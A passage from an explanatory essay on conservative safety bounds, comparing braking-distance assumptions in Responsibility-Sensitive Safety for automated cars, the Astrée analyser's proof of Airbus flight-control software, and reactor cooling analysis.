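| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour | Space needed to change lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 36 m | 2,600 | 78 m |
| 9 m/s² | 61 m | 1,600 | 128 m |
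| No limit | 111 m | 900 | 228 m |

Raising the assumed limit on the front car's braking from 6 to 9 reduces the lane's capacity by more than a third in this idealised traffic. It also rules out lane changes into gaps between 78 and 128 metres. With no limit, each car must assume the one in front could stop instantly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

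The tighter assumption can be false. If the rear car keeps 36 metres and the front car brakes at 9 m/s², then in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 57 km/h. The rear car would avoid the crash if it also braked at 9 m/s², because the formula allows for it braking at only 5 m/s². A crash requires several things to go wrong together, as in the reactor calculation, but nobody has estimated the probability of that combination.

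The mathematics is the easy part. When the gap first becomes too small, the rear car still has just enough room to stop, so a car that always responds correctly never hits the one in front. The proof treats each pair of cars separately, and the car then obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. Extra cars therefore do not multiply the combinations, unlike extra variables in the set-based calculations. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes formal proofs of the distance rules for cars travelling in the same and in opposite directions. Even for these few equations, people had to break the arithmetic into intermediate steps before it became tractable.

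### Who decides what is reasonable

No measurement could establish 9 m/s² as the right value for every car, tyre and road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger *B* makes the model more sound but less useful. They want regulators to choose the values, and would allow different ones for wet or icy roads. The chosen values would set what drivers and machines may assume about one another.

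Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) counts as "sound" if it matches how people interpret a driver's legal duty of care, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound containing everything that could happen. *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) similarly defines a car as being in a safe state if braking as hard as possible would free it from responsibility, even if an accident happens. A passenger might reasonably care more about avoiding the accident than about who is responsible. But a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop nearby cars from swerving into it, so requiring an absolute guarantee against accidents would keep the car off the road.

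Modellers also have to limit the scope of each rule. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, works through the case of two cars in a single lane and explicitly assumes that nothing like a comet intervenes. It acknowledges that the prescribed responses can be "quite harsh", reducing comfort and using more fuel.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, lists the behaviours of other road users about which a safety model must make assumptions in common traffic situations, such as how hard a car ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. The assumptions have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable". The standard does not fix the numbers, so a developer still has to choose and defend them. A common list makes it harder to forget a behaviour, but it can't determine whether braking at 9 m/s² is foreseeable and braking at 10 m/s² is not. Records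 of real braking could show how often drivers exceed each value, but someone would still have to decide how rare harder braking must be before the model can ignore it.

Developers can also improve the car. If the rear car's guaranteed braking rose from 5 m/s² to 7, the minimum gap with *B* at 9 would fall from 61 metres to 34. That is shorter than the gap under the more optimistic assumption about the front car, and developers would need to know about only their own brakes and the road surface.

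### False alarms in flight-control software

Engineers can read everything that determines what a program does, which they can't do for a reactor or a driver. But a program can run in too many ways to check one at a time. Abstract interpretation, the range-based method described earlier, covers all of them at once. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977.

Loops can cause false alarms. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 on every cycle until it reaches 100. An analyser that follows the cycles finds the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and so on. Because a loop may run millions of times, the analyser instead jumps to a wider range that may hold for every cycle, a step called widening, and then checks that one more cycle cannot take the counter outside it. If it jumps straight to "0 or more", the range is sound but includes values too large for the computer to store, so the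 analyser raises a false alarm. If it first tries 100 as the upper limit, it finds the range 0 to 100 and raises no alarm.

A proof of safety requires that no false alarms remain, unless an engineer can rule each one out by hand. In 2001 the Cousots and their colleagues in Paris began building an analyser, Astrée, to reduce false alarms for the software that controls Airbus aircraft. It checks for run-time errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and reading outside an array. The team's starting point, a general-purpose analyser, raised about 1,200 false alarms on one flight-control program. Their refinements cut this to 11, and to 3 on some versions. In November 2003 Astrée took under an hour and a half on an ordinary computer to prove that the A340's primary flight-control program, with 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors.

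If each of the original alarms had taken an engineer a day to dismiss, 1,200 would have taken more than five working years. The team instead looked for the causes that many alarms had in common. A typical one was the digital filter, which smooths a sensor's readings by combining each new reading with earlier results. For example, a filter might calculate

new value = 1.5 × last value − 0.7 × the value before it + new reading.

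If the readings stay between −1 and 1 and the filter starts at 0, its output stays between about −9.3 and 9.3. Ordinary ranges don't track how the two earlier values are related, so after ten steps they allow outputs of about 500, and the ranges keep growing. If the analyser keeps the pair of values inside a suitable ellipse, it can prove a limit of about 14 that holds at every step. That is about 50% larger than the true limit, but easily tight enough to rule out an overflow.

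Someone had to recognise the filter and know which ellipse works. The team added special methods for filters, relations between pairs of variables, and combinations of true-or-false conditions, with settings that let users adapt these methods to related programs. Experts took about two years to reach the A340 result, on code that was written in an unusually regular style and avoided features that make analysis difficult. Many of the alarms could return on a different kind of program.

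The engineers also had to supply facts from outside the program that Astrée cannot check, including ranges for some sensor readings and the longest time the software could run without a restart. A proof that the program never divides by zero also does not show that it flies the aircraft well. The experts needed to understand filters and computer arithmetic in detail, but could ignore weather, pilots and almost all of aerodynamics.

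### Where the knowledge was needed

| | Reactor cooling | Automated driving | Flight-control software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the bounds | Government commissioners, after a hearing | Developers, who want regulators to settle the values | The analyser, from ranges that engineers supplied |
| What bounding left out | Exactly how the accident would unfold | What each driver intends | Which inputs will arrive, and in what order |
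| Cost of looseness | Up to $127m a plant in lost power, and effort spent on the wrong accident | Longer gaps, fewer cars and fewer lane changes | Engineers' time on false alarms |
| How people learn that a bound is false | Experiments | A car that brakes harder than assumed | A sensor reading outside its stated range |

For reactors, conservative bounds mostly postponed the need for detailed knowledge. Plants could operate for years before anyone could model the accident realistically, which is an achievement and the strongest evidence here for the advocates' case. Only owners who wanted to recover the power lost to cautious assumptions had to acquire much of the knowledge those assumptions had let them do without.

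For driving, engineers replaced a model of human intentions with a few numbers, probably permanently. More research on drivers could inform the choice of *B*, but the choice also depends on how much risk and delay people will accept from one another. The engineers exchanged a hard problem in psychology for a smaller one in law and public policy. That problem still requires judgment, but a regulator can make the judgment in public and revise it.

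Software comes closest to the ideal in which people learn details only where a bound is too loose. Each false alarm pointed to a particular line of code, and an expert could trace it to the dependence that the analyser had lost. A reactor calculation that gave too high a temperature did not show which assumptions were responsible, so researchers needed years of experiments to find the ones that mattered. The analyser also met the discrimination requirement easily, because the correct program and a program that overflows have different text.

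This method of learning has a weakness outside software, because it directs effort to bounds that cost somebody money, and a false bound may cost nothing until there is an accident. Much of the research that exposed the faulty heat-loss formula and the omitted boiling also helped show that reactors had spare margin. If the original assumptions had left out the same processes but been loose enough to satisfy everyone, plant owners would have had little reason to pay for the experiments that revealed the omissions.
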